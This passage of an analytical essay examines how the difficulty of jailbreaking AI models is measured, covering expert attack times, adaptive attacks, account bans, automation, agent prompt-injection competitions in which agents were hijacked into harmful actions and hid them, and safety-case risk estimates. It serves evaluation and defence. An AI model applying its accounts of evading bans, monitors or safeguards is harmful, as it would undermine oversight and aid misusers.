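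Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones, but still considered the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours real progress. That seems right, because breaking the newer system took original work from a specialist, whereas anyone could look up the attack that broke the older one.

### Searches that end without success

As safeguards improve, more searches for jailbreaks will end because the testers run out of time. These failures are harder to interpret than successes. Suppose three experts separately attack the same model. One succeeds after 2 hours and another after 7, while the third gives up after 20. We can conclude that the third expert would have needed more than 20 hours, but not whether success was one hour away or 2,000.

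Leaving out the failed search gives an average of 4.5 hours, which makes the model look too weak because it drops the most difficult search. Treating the failure as a success at 20 hours gives 9.7 hours, which is still too low. If the chance of success stays constant, the standard estimate is the total time divided by the number of successes:

(2 + 7 + 20) / 2 = 14.5 hours

If the 20-hour failure were the only search, it would give only a weak lower bound on the average time experts need to find a jailbreak. Estimating that average means dividing total search time by the number of successes, and there would be none. Even if experts needed just seven hours on average, about 6% of searches would last 20 hours without success, since *e*^(−20/7) ≈ 0.06. With 95% confidence, the failure rules out only averages below about 6.7 hours, so the average could be 10 hours or 10,000.

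This is why the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measure two different things. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak, while the $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is the cost FAR.AI's search had reached without finding one. The strongest models might therefore cost 240 times as much to break as the weakest, or many thousands of times as much.

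The bound also holds only for the methods used in the search. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave explained that the test left out attacks that adjust after each refusal. An attacker who learns from refusals might find a jailbreak for much less than $14,000, and the test doesn't show how much less.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues got past most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Experts also adapt, trying something else when the system blocks an attack, which is partly why the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is more informative than results from a fixed set of attacks. But that measurement is informative only until the defence changes, and companies usually change it as soon as they learn of a jailbreak.

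Tests of a repaired system often reuse known attacks. OpenAI reported that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its outside red-teaming campaigns. After Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. These repairs are worth making because an attacker may well start with a known technique. But a company could block every known jailbreak after each round of testing while experts still needed only six hours to find another. Security depends on how long it takes to find the next jailbreak, and the institute couldn't measure that for GPT-5.5 because of the configuration fault.

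Refusal rates have the same limitation unless the attacks adapt to the model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. That is a considerable improvement on those tests, but an expert who concentrates on the remaining 8.5% might need five times as long as before, or hardly any longer.

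### Realistic budgets, access and account bans

Companies can reply that most attackers are very different from the institute's testers. Anthropic argues that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks take a lot of resources, and that other layers limit the damage if one succeeds. It told customers that Fable 5 could probably never be fully robust. It said it wanted the cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's interim result is roughly consistent with that aim for long malicious tasks, but not for single questions, where a jailbreak took only a few hours.

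How much an extra seven hours helps depends on how much time the attacker has. Suppose an expert has one hour, and the chance of success is constant throughout the search. If the average search takes 10 minutes, the expert has a 99.8% chance of succeeding within the hour. If it takes seven hours, the chance is 13%. An expert with 160 hours, about a month of working time, is almost certain to succeed in either case. The same safeguard can therefore stop most merely curious people but delay a well-funded group by no more than a day.

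Account bans could add to the effort a jailbreak takes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card describes monitoring that sends accounts for automated review, and sometimes human review, once they reach a set level of cyber risk. OpenAI may then restrict an account, block more of its requests, or suspend or ban it. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's developer interface can give each one an identifier, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest. OpenAI also keeps some of the model's more powerful cyber abilities for customers who have verified their identity.

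A test that measures only search time can miss the work of replacing banned accounts. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a minute for seven hours, or 420 attempts, and the monitors flag half of them. If the company closes an account after 10 flags, the attacker needs 21 accounts. If each of the 20 replacements takes 15 minutes to set up, the search takes 12 hours instead of seven. For many people, finding 21 sets of personal and payment details would be a bigger obstacle than the extra five hours. On these invented numbers, the time in the institute's comparison would considerably understate the effort required.

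Bans do much less against someone who already has a working jailbreak, because that person may need only a few attempts. Two of the four criteria that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 for scoring jailbreak severity cover this problem. "Discoverability" is how easily someone can obtain the technique, and "ease of weaponization" is how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack. Expert search time measures neither. A jailbreak that took 100 hours to find could take the next user a minute if its finder published it, or another 100 hours if its finder kept it secret. The defenders' reply is therefore strongest when attackers must find jailbreaks themselves on a monitored service, and it depends on the company discovering and fixing jailbreaks before they spread.

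### Whether automation makes expert time cheaper

The institute's figures count hours of human work, but AI and other software can do a growing share of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The cheapest jailbreak in FAR.AI's automated search, against Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards, cost $24 to find. These results suggest that an attacker may not need to pay for a specialist's time with every new jailbreak.

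Expert time can fall much faster than the full cost of an attack, which is roughly

*C* = *w* · *h* + *p* · *n*

Here *w* is the expert's hourly pay, *h* is the number of hours, *p* is the price of one query to the model and *n* is the number of queries. Suppose an expert earning $200 an hour works for seven hours and makes 500 queries at 2 cents each. The attack costs $1,410, nearly all of it pay. With automation, the expert might work for half an hour while the software makes 20,000 queries, for a total of $500. Expert time falls by a factor of 14, but the cost falls by a factor of less than three, and the number of queries rises fortyfold, which gives the company's monitors more to notice.

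The formula leaves out the work of building the tools. FAR.AI's prices also exclude this work, because they apply to an attacker who already has its toolkit. The more jailbreaks a toolkit finds, the less building time each one represents. If a toolkit took 500 expert hours to build and found 250 jailbreaks, building it would add two hours per jailbreak. Someone who obtained a finished toolkit wouldn't need to spend those hours.

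Defenders use automation too. OpenAI used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improve GPT-5.6's protection against them, and Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers partly on attacks generated by automated red-teamers. If both sides become ten times as productive, the expert time per jailbreak might not change. The published results suggest that automation has made some leading models easy to attack. They don't show how much it has reduced the effort needed to break the best-protected ones, because none compares the same experts attacking the same system with and without automated tools.

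### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would have experts attack older and newer systems during the same period, with each system's original safeguards in place. The organisers would assign the experts at random, so that differences in skill and experience didn't favour one system. They would include some experts who had attacked earlier versions and some who hadn't, to show how much of the speed comes from experience with a particular company's safeguards. They would also have to choose systems from several companies before seeing any results.

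To compare systems fairly across years, all testers would need to use the same tasks and definition of success. Anthropic built its cyber tests from tasks that much less capable models, at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. The shared tasks would similarly have to be ones that even the oldest system could do without its safeguards. Graders would judge the answers against those of the unprotected model, without knowing which system had produced them.

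Each expert would have a fixed amount of time, perhaps 100 hours, and the organisers would report every search, including the failures. They could show the share of searches that had succeeded after one hour, 10 hours and 100 hours, rather than a single average. They would also record queries, spending and the number of accounts used. Some experts would work with automated tools and others without, and some would face normal account bans while others had unlimited access. After each company fixed the jailbreaks found, new experts would attack the repaired system.

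Such a test would be expensive but feasible. If the chance of success stays constant during a search, testers would need about 33 successful searches per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the average time. With averages of seven and 14 hours, that would take about 700 expert hours for one pair of systems. Detecting a tenfold rise would take only about four successes per system.

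Access may be harder to arrange than money. Companies would have to keep old models and their classifiers available, and let outsiders attack new ones on the same terms. The institute depends on their cooperation, and Ticong reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Mythos 5.1 is a restricted version with fewer safeguards, so testing it would have revealed little about the protections on the public version, Fable 5.1. But if companies can choose which systems outsiders test, nobody may measure how long the weakest safeguards take to break.

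## Do the gains extend beyond a few developers, harms and chat systems?

The best-documented gains concern requests about biological and chemical weapons made directly to chat models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some other developers have improved too, and leading models now resist many attempts to hijack them through the emails and web pages they read. But results still vary widely between harms, developers and products. The reports' most quoted figure, that attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts, comes from attacks on AI agents and is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

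### Harms that are easier and harder to screen for

Companies have put most of their effort into a short list of severe risks. According to Bengio's Second Key Update, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most capable models by November 2025. These frameworks deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Fraud is not a main subject, although far more people probably try to use AI to commit fraud than to make nerve agents.

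Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so a company can refuse such questions without turning away many legitimate users. In cybersecurity, engineers and criminals often make the same request. An engineer who wants to know how dangerous a software flaw is may ask a model to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a criminal may ask for the same code in the same words. Fraud raises a similar problem, because a phishing email can have the same text as a shop's routine notice that a payment has failed.

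A better classifier can't fully solve this, because some harmful requests have the same wording as legitimate ones. Suppose 10,000 engineers and 100 criminals ask for exploits, and 80 of the criminals word their requests exactly as the engineers do. A filter that uses only the text and never refuses an engineer can stop at most the other 20. If it refuses half of the ambiguous requests at random, it stops 40 more criminals but turns away 5,000 engineers. To do better, the company has to find out who is asking, which is why OpenAI reserves some cyber abilities for customers who have verified their identity.

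Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows that a model can get better at refusing some malicious requests and worse at refusing others. Without extra safeguards, Sonnet 4.5 refused 95.6% of openly malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tool, up from 80.0% for Sonnet 4. It also helped with 87.0% of defensive requests, such as writing a report on a piece of malware, up from 54.3%. But when an innocent-sounding request came with a malicious file, it refused only 52.4% of the time, down from 77.0%. Anthropic raised this rate to 96.3% by adding instructions and a reminder to check each file, which also slightly increased the model's help with defensive requests. These tests measure the model's judgement of ordinary requests, so they are weak evidence about how it would respond to a jailbreak.

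Less severe harms get less attention, and some models handle them poorly. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared commercial models in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) and found that failures on single prompts clustered in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The right answer in these areas depends heavily on context. A novelist may need a character to use a slur, and a nurse may ask about a dose that would be dangerous for someone else. A high failure rate here may partly reflect disagreement about what the model should refuse, so it is less alarming than the same rate for weapons.

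### Independent tests of other developers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese models against American ones. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models, and its R1-0528 model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions while working as an agent. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different ranges, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, but the gap is about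 the same.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, CAISI is a US government body, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the results partly as a matter of national security. Second, CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, without any filters DeepSeek might add to its own service, whereas GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through systems their developers control. The comparison was therefore partly between models alone and complete products. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the American models included gpt-oss, which also has published weights.

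By the middle of 2026, at least one Chinese developer had narrowed the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share in either case. The best jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed, so some of the apparent successes would have been little use to an attacker.

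The same model never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit over many steps. These tasks had no openly malicious framing, so GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise stated bad intentions but not to limit dangerous help. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, so the heavy protection of biology at Anthropic and OpenAI is not an industry standard. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards for comparison.

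CAISI again ran GLM-5.2 itself, but tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on. It warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison still overstates GLM-5.2's resistance to misuse by people who download it, since they can remove its refusals.

DeepSeek has shown less progress. In FAR.AI's stress test, low-skilled attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in nearly every attempt. Protection can also vary widely within a single company's range. Cisco found that the success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation was about 45 percentage points lower with Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode on. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money may unknowingly lose most of the protection.

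Even a leading company's model may resist single prompts but be jailbroken in a longer conversation. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a firm that tests AI systems, raised its success rate in jailbreaking OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns.

### Attacks on agents

In an indirect prompt injection, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking, the hostile instructions reach an agent through material it reads, so some defences against jailbreaks don't apply. Banning the user's account doesn't help, because the user is the victim. Filters for dangerous subjects don't help much, because the attacker may want the agent to do an ordinary office task, such as forwarding a payroll file, which is harmful only when the wrong person asks for it.

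*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the largest body of evidence on agents from that year, a competition held from 8 March to 6 April. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, for prizes totalling $171,800. In one job the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's file. Attackers eventually succeeded against every model in every type of task the organisers set.

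Participants could attack directly, as the user, or indirectly, through material the agent read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The difference was greatest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases (4.2% direct, 36.8% indirect), and smaller for forbidden content (4.8% and 15.9%). Participants chose what to attack and how, so the two groups are not perfectly matched, but a gap this large suggests that models of early 2025 were much better at resisting attacks from the user than attacks in the material they read.

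*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported a second competition, devoted entirely to indirect attacks, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary of urgent messages.

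Attacks sometimes succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other Claude and GPT models were near the lower end. These rates exclude hijackings that the user could have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. But the test otherwise favoured attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the study, though participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

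The overall success rate was 3.2%, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks a year earlier. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the earlier competition counted sessions, which could include several attempts, while the later one counted individual attempts and usually required concealment.

Running the same attacks against every model gives a fairer comparison. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked in the competition and reran them against all 13 models, plus two from outside the competition. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Up to 369 of them had been selected because they worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have inflated its rate. Even if all of those worked again, its rate on the rest would be about 36%, so the improvement at Google looks real. On Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks worked 2.5% of the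 time.

More capable models in the competition were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability, which would explain why the gains have spread unevenly.

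An agent's task can affect its vulnerability to attack as much as its developer does. Anthropic publishes separate attack success rates for different kinds of work, and the table below combines its results for three models. The Sonnet 4.5 figures are 100% minus Anthropic's prevention scores.

| Model | Kind of work | Attempts allowed | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
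| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Running commands | One per test | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Email, messages and documents | One per test | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Operating a computer | One per test | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
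| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from two VentureBeat reports. Attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, but an attacker would probably have succeeded within 200 attempts if the model had been operating a computer through its screen. Added safeguards helped in every case with figures both with and without them, but much less for computer use than for commands. With safeguards on, Sonnet 4.5 had the same 17.4% rate for computer use as its predecessor, Sonnet 4, so the new generation brought no measurable gain there.

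Opus 4.8 appears to resist attacks less well in coding tasks than the older Opus 4.6. It was tested with an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, and VentureBeat adds that the model's results differ by a factor of ten between kinds of work. The attacks may have become stronger between the two tests. If so, even one company's own figures can't be compared directly between system cards.

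Anthropic's later cards report further gains. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. It later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside benchmark of indirect injections. Other companies have published few comparable figures. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't include measurements of how attack success rises as attackers keep trying. The detailed evidence of progress therefore comes mostly from Anthropic, which also tends to score best.

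### Where the ten-attempt figure comes from

The test behind the statement that attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts was quite different from a skilled person trying to get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot. The statement is easy to misread that way, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* repeats the 50% without saying what kind of test produced it.

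The 2025 competition's organisers put the successful attacks through a stricter automated judge, then kept up to five for each combination of model and task. The remaining 4,700 attacks became the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Gray Swan ran it on 23 models, producing the results that the reports took from Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5.

In that benchmark, the ten-attempt score is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to ten attacks works. If a model faces ten attacks on each of 40 tasks, and at least one works on 20 of those tasks, it scores 50%, even if only 20 of the 400 attacks succeeded. The "attackers" in the reports' sentence are a stored collection of attacks, chosen from about 1.8 million attempts because they had already worked on some model. Each is therefore much stronger than an average person's attempt, but the attacks are fixed and can't be improved in response to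 a refusal.

The figure also covers attacks by hostile users as well as hidden instructions, so it doesn't isolate indirect injection. The benchmark's four categories are leaks of private data, harmful goals, forbidden content and forbidden actions. Some of the tests resemble jailbreaks, since a user is trying to talk an agent into something it should refuse. But the targets are agents with tools and rules set by an imaginary employer, so the score doesn't measure how hard it is to get weapons instructions from a commercial chatbot with its classifiers running.

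In the original paper, most of the 19 models tested broke their rules on nearly all tasks within ten queries, so "about half" was not typical of every model either. The reports' figure presumably describes the stronger models on Anthropic's chart, or an average that those models lowered.

### From ten attempts to one

There is good evidence that attempts are not independent. If they were, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts would mean a chance of about 6.7% per attempt, so a developer who reports 7% per attempt and a critic who reports 50% over ten could be describing the same model.

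Tasks differ in difficulty. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, the model would score 25% with one attempt and about 50% with either ten or a hundred. Someone who knew only the ten-attempt score and assumed that attempts were independent would predict 6.7% for one attempt and 99.9% for a hundred. Such differences in difficulty always make the true average for a single attempt higher than that assumption suggests, and the gain from further attempts smaller.

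According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers using Gray Swan's benchmark got past the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Assuming independence therefore gives a roughly accurate estimate for ten attempts but far too high an estimate for a hundred.

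The 2026 competition results suggest the same thing. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 tasks, or roughly 324 per task if they spread their efforts evenly. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken the model on about 30 tasks, but they broke it on only 13. Uneven effort may account for part of the difference, but some tasks were probably much harder than others.

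An attack that has worked once is also more likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model on that same model, at least half succeeded. For Opus 4.5, this made a proven attack about a hundred times as likely to succeed as a new attempt. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker who breaks the strongest system has a good chance of breaking the others with little extra effort. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker Chinese model, worked on Opus 4.5.

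One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. A small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes. An average over 464 participants is a poor estimate of how any one of them will do, since most will do worse and a few far better.

The ten-attempt figure is also out of date for the strongest models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt on the same benchmark and describes the rate as still near zero after a hundred. This is a very large improvement against known attacks, but those attacks date from early 2025, and developers have had time to train against similar ones. CAISI has argued that tests of agent hijacking need to adapt as systems improve, and its work on GLM-5.2 shows why.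 None of 31 public attacks hijacked that model, but when an automated tool searched for new attacks, the model was hijacked in fewer rounds than the American models were.

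## Does a costlier jailbreak mean less harm?

Making jailbreaks harder probably prevents a good deal of misuse, because many people who would like to misuse a model won't spend long trying. It does much less to stop persistent attackers, and a single published jailbreak or a poorly protected rival model can undo much of the benefit. Nobody has measured how much harm a given increase in difficulty prevents. Researchers have worked out how a company could estimate it, but the estimate depends heavily on guesses about how persistent attackers are.

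### How an imperfect safeguard can still help

A safeguard that experts can beat may still stop people who give up after a few refusals. It also delays people who persist, and they leave more evidence the longer they try. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's web page on how it handles misuse, describes a cycle in which investigators detect suspicious activity, identify who is behind it if they can, ban the accounts and use what they learned to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic can sometimes detect misuse before outsiders could. Social media companies can spot a propaganda campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic "may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built", according to the company's statement in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

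The main objection is that one person can publish a universal jailbreak for everyone else to copy. Attackers can also switch to another model. FAR.AI found that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others, and someone who only wants an answer will use the easiest one that can give it. If the attacker switches to a downloaded model, the original company can no longer see what they are doing.

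Even some of Anthropic's critics accept that safeguards help. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company's standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, though never zero. These are general judgements, and how much harm a costlier jailbreak prevents depends on how many people give up, how dangerous they were and what they do next.

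### A thousand would-be misusers

Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a model in a given year. Of these, 300 would spend at least ten minutes trying to get past its safeguards, and 20 of the 300 would spend at least seven hours. The numbers of people are invented, but the two times are roughly how long the AI Security Institute's experts needed to jailbreak the earlier and later systems they tested. For simplicity, assume everyone needs the same time to find a jailbreak.

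If a jailbreak takes ten minutes, 300 people succeed. If it takes seven hours, only 20 do, a drop of 93%. Another large increase in the time required might stop all of the remaining 20 or none of them, depending on how much longer they would keep trying.

The harm probably falls by a smaller percentage than the number of successful attackers, because persistent people tend to be more dangerous. Suppose each of the 280 who give up had a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident with the model's help, and each of the other 20 has a 2% chance. The expected number of incidents then falls from 0.68 to 0.40, a 41% drop.

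Some of the 280 will also try another model. If 200 of them switch to one that is half as useful for their purposes, the safeguards prevent 0.18 expected incidents instead of 0.28. The reduction falls from 41% to 26%, which is still worthwhile but far below 93%.

Now suppose one of the 20 publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy in a minute. All 300 can use it until the company blocks it. If the would-be misusers' attempts are spread evenly over the year and the jailbreak works for *d* days, the number who succeed is 20 + 280 × *d*/365.

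| Days the published jailbreak works | People who succeed that year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 30 | 43 |
| 90 | 89 |
| 365 | 300 |

A company that fixes the jailbreak quickly therefore keeps most of the benefit of its safeguards. But a one-minute jailbreak may also attract people who would not have spent ten minutes. If 600 of the 1,000 would spend a minute, a 30-day gap lets 68 people through. If the jailbreak worked all year, the company would be worse off than with the ten-minute one. The table's figures also depend on people arriving gradually. If hundreds are already waiting for a jailbreak, they could all use it on the first day.

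A higher cost makes a jailbreak less likely to be published, because fewer people find it. If each finder has a 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 95% with 300 finders and 18% with 20. However, many people who look for jailbreaks are not among the 1,000. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that people who don't plan to misuse a model may still find jailbreaks and share them with people who do.

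### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards stop people from using it. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote an example of the second kind for an imaginary company. The company must show that its AI assistant increases the expected harm from one route to disaster by no more than a set amount.

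The company starts with red-teaming. Experts write a set of harmful requests that someone following that route would need answered, and paid red-teamers try to get the answers. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours.

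Account bans would constantly interrupt this test, so the company only simulates them. It tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds the time needed to replace the account to their score. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't try. If a red-teamer would have lost three accounts and each takes eight hours to replace, the company adds 24 hours.

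Next, experts estimate how long attackers would persist. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks. The expected yearly harm is

*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. *f*(*t*) is the distribution of attempts by the time *t* people spend on them, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The company calculates *R* with the protected assistant and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

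The red-team results enter through *p*(*t*). If an attacker can make use of *Q* answers a day, getting *r* answers from an unprotected model takes *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past them for *r* requests, so

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

The attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer. Suppose a plan requires 90 answers and the attacker can use three a day, so it takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If safeguards add 20 days, spread evenly over the requests, an attacker who gives up after 30 days will have only 54 answers. Getting through that many with an unprotected model would have taken 18 days.

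A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and keeps working would add only about one working day to this plan. But the imaginary company updates its models every 24 hours to block jailbreaks it knows about. If it caught the attacker's jailbreak every day, and each replacement took seven hours to find, the attacker would need 30 searches totaling 210 hours, or about 26 working days. How quickly the company detects and fixes jailbreaks can therefore matter more than how long the first one took to find.

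After release, red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses. They also watch social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and can buy them as an attacker would. If the company expects the risk to exceed its limit, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed a long time to finish their plans, so a response within a month would be fast enough.

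### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though a company could compensate by choosing cautious values. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The least certain input is probably attackers' persistence. A company can time its red-teamers, but it has to ask experts how long a would-be terrorist would keep trying. In the example of 1,000 people, if 60 people rather than the assumed 20 would spend seven hours trying, three times as many would get through, and red-teaming would not reveal the mistake.

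The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. This seems doubtful, because news of an easy method could persuade more people to try. The one-month deadline starts only when the company sees the danger. A jailbreak that spreads in a private group might go unnoticed for much longer, even if the company's red team watches public forums and black markets.

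Three months' warning is plausible for a plan that takes a novice months to carry out, but a cyberattack might need only a few answers and a few hours. Clymer and colleagues accept that a company probably couldn't respond in time to such fast harms, and leave the problem to future work. Their example also doesn't cover skilled attackers, who may need only one answer.

Attackers who switch models create a further difficulty, because the calculation compares the world with the assistant to the world without it. If a rival's model already gives novices the same help, the new assistant adds almost no risk, however weak its safeguards are. That may be correct for one company's decision, but several companies could each justify weak safeguards by pointing to the others. A regulator would need to look at the total risk as well as the risk each product adds.

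### What documented misuse can show

People get useful work out of safeguarded models before companies catch them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected state-backed groups, criminals, spyware vendors and political activists had used Claude for hacking, surveillance, fraud, propaganda and weapons software. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that some individuals completed break-ins within two to three hours and handled dozens of victims in parallel.

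OpenAI has published similar reports for two and a half years. In June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of banned accounts, probably from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* followed in August, and in October *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covered one operation from Russia and one from Iran.

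Cases like these are poor evidence about deterrence because they leave out people who gave up and people the company never noticed. Anthropic chose its cases because they were novel or notable, so they are also weak evidence of how common misuse is. Many of the tasks may not have needed a jailbreak. A request for a political comment or a database looks like ordinary work, so making jailbreaks harder wouldn't stop it.

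Only one case in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, which have stronger safeguards, and that case was a campaign to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This is encouraging, because successful deterrence would produce the same pattern. But Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and attackers could still use older Claude models. Some may have been deterred from using Fable and done the same work with Opus.

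In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They concluded that attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, though they noted that better detection may explain part of the rise. Deterrence could produce the same pattern. If 61% of the low-risk users had given up and everyone else had stayed, the share would have risen to 56% with no new users rated medium risk or higher. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts for which they had enough detail, so their figures can't show whether total misuse rose or fell.

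Individual cases show more about how attackers get around bans. One group stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks, so its activity would have looked like a legitimate customer's. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot of sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, which would not stand out as heavy use. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that ran on local models, so closing the account had no effect on the finished system.

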